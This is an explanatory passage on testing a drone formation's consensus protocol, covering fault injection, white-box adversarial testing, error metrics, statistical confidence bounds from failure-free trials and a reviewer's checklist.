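Model checking can't find errors that exist only in the real code. Antithesis, which sells testing software, reports finding bugs in implementations of the Raft protocol. It also says many consensus failures remain unsolved because engineers can't reproduce them. A simulator should therefore record its random choices and the order of messages so that testers can replay a failure exactly.

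### Injecting faults

The next step is to run the real software while testers cause faults deliberately.

| Fault | How to inject it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Drop random messages, silence one drone, then split the formation in two | Hover if there is no decision by the deadline |
| Delay | Hold messages back and deliver them out of order | Widen old limits and ignore votes that arrive too late |
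| Equivocation | Send two neighbours different signed reports from one drone | Never reach different decisions |
| Clock error | Set one clock fast and another slow | Count the error as extra age |

Testing each fault alone makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but the four faults can also occur in 11 combinations of two or more. In the earlier altitude example, the formation could still pass with either two liars or a 0.4 s delay, but both together could force it to hover.

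Testers should also exceed the design limits, for instance with three liars or a delay of 150 ms where the design assumes 100 ms. The guarantees no longer apply beyond those limits, but a formation that hovers is much better than one that passes.

### Using attackers who know the defence

Random faults rarely expose the weakest point of a defence, so the attacking team should have the source code, the value of f and every threshold, and should be able to change its messages after seeing the drones' responses. It should try separately to make the formation pass when the helicopter is at 114 m and to make it hover when the helicopter is at 121 m. The second attack will sometimes succeed because two liars can force a fallback, so the test should measure how often it succeeds and how much effort it takes.

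Some attackers in the test should behave honestly for most of it, then tell one important lie. Such attacks are easy to overlook. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up over several sessions.

After the designers fix a weakness, the attackers need to try again with full knowledge of the fix. Otherwise the test shows only that the old attack no longer works.

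### What to measure

A high rate of agreement can hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose two designs each undergo 1,000 trials, 500 with the helicopter at a safe height and 500 with it too low.

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in agreement | 99% | 92% |
| Needless hovers when passing was safe | 5 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| Passes when the helicopter was too low | 10 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
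| Longest disagreement | 3.0 s | 0.1 s |

Design A agrees more often but is far more dangerous. The rate of each kind of error should be calculated using only the cases where that error could occur, because a test with few low helicopters gives a design few chances to make an unsafe pass.

The length of the longest disagreement matters more than the average length. If 999 disagreements last 0.1 s and one lasts 3 s, the average is only 0.103 s, but a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 60 m during the longest one.

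### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, so after N trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Design B made no unsafe passes in 500 trials with a low helicopter, which puts its rate of unsafe passes in such trials below about 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, or nearly six years at one trial a minute.

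Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that passing a small number of tests is weak evidence of reliability. Each version passed 200 tests, which bounded its failure rate at 1.5%. The worst version then failed 9,656 of a million further tests, or almost 1%. A program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 tests.

Testers can't get a stronger bound by multiplying the bounds for several versions, because that assumes the versions fail independently. If they did, three versions with a bound of 1.5% each would fail together at most about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish this independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

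The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand simulations that reuse ten weather recordings are not 3,000 independent trials of the weather. A software update can introduce new faults, so testers should restart the count after each update. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and testers can't return to 3/N by leaving that trial out. The rule doesn't bound the failure rate under deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose a condition that the tests missed.

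### A reviewer's checklist

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| At most two drones fail together | A list of shared parts, software and conditions, with failure records for each | Two drones show the same fault at once |
| Stated uncertainty covers the real error | NEES within its limit for each age of report, measured with a separate instrument | True altitudes fall outside the stated range |
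| Messages and clocks stay within their limits | Measurements under heavy radio traffic and interference | Logs show delays or clock errors above the assumed maximum |
| Two liars can't cause an unsafe pass | Attacks by a team that knows the code and thresholds | The altitude estimate follows one or two drones' reports |
| Honest drones never decide differently | A model check that finds planted mistakes, and fault injection on the real code | Two logs show different decisions on one proposal |
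| Decisions arrive before the deadline | Timed trials with two stalling leaders and lost messages | Leader changes become frequent and decisions arrive later |
| Every drone can still hover | Braking tests at the last permitted moment, with the strongest permitted wind and a low battery | Drones stop outside their slots or drift once they have stopped |
| Needless hovers are rare | Their rate in trials where passing was safe, with and without attackers | Operators start to override the fallback |
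| Different models or sensors provide independent checks | Shared errors on difficult cases, compared with the number expected by chance | They give the same wrong answer |
| The failure rate is below a stated limit | Enough clean, independent trials of the current version in realistic conditions | The software, route or weather differs from the tests |
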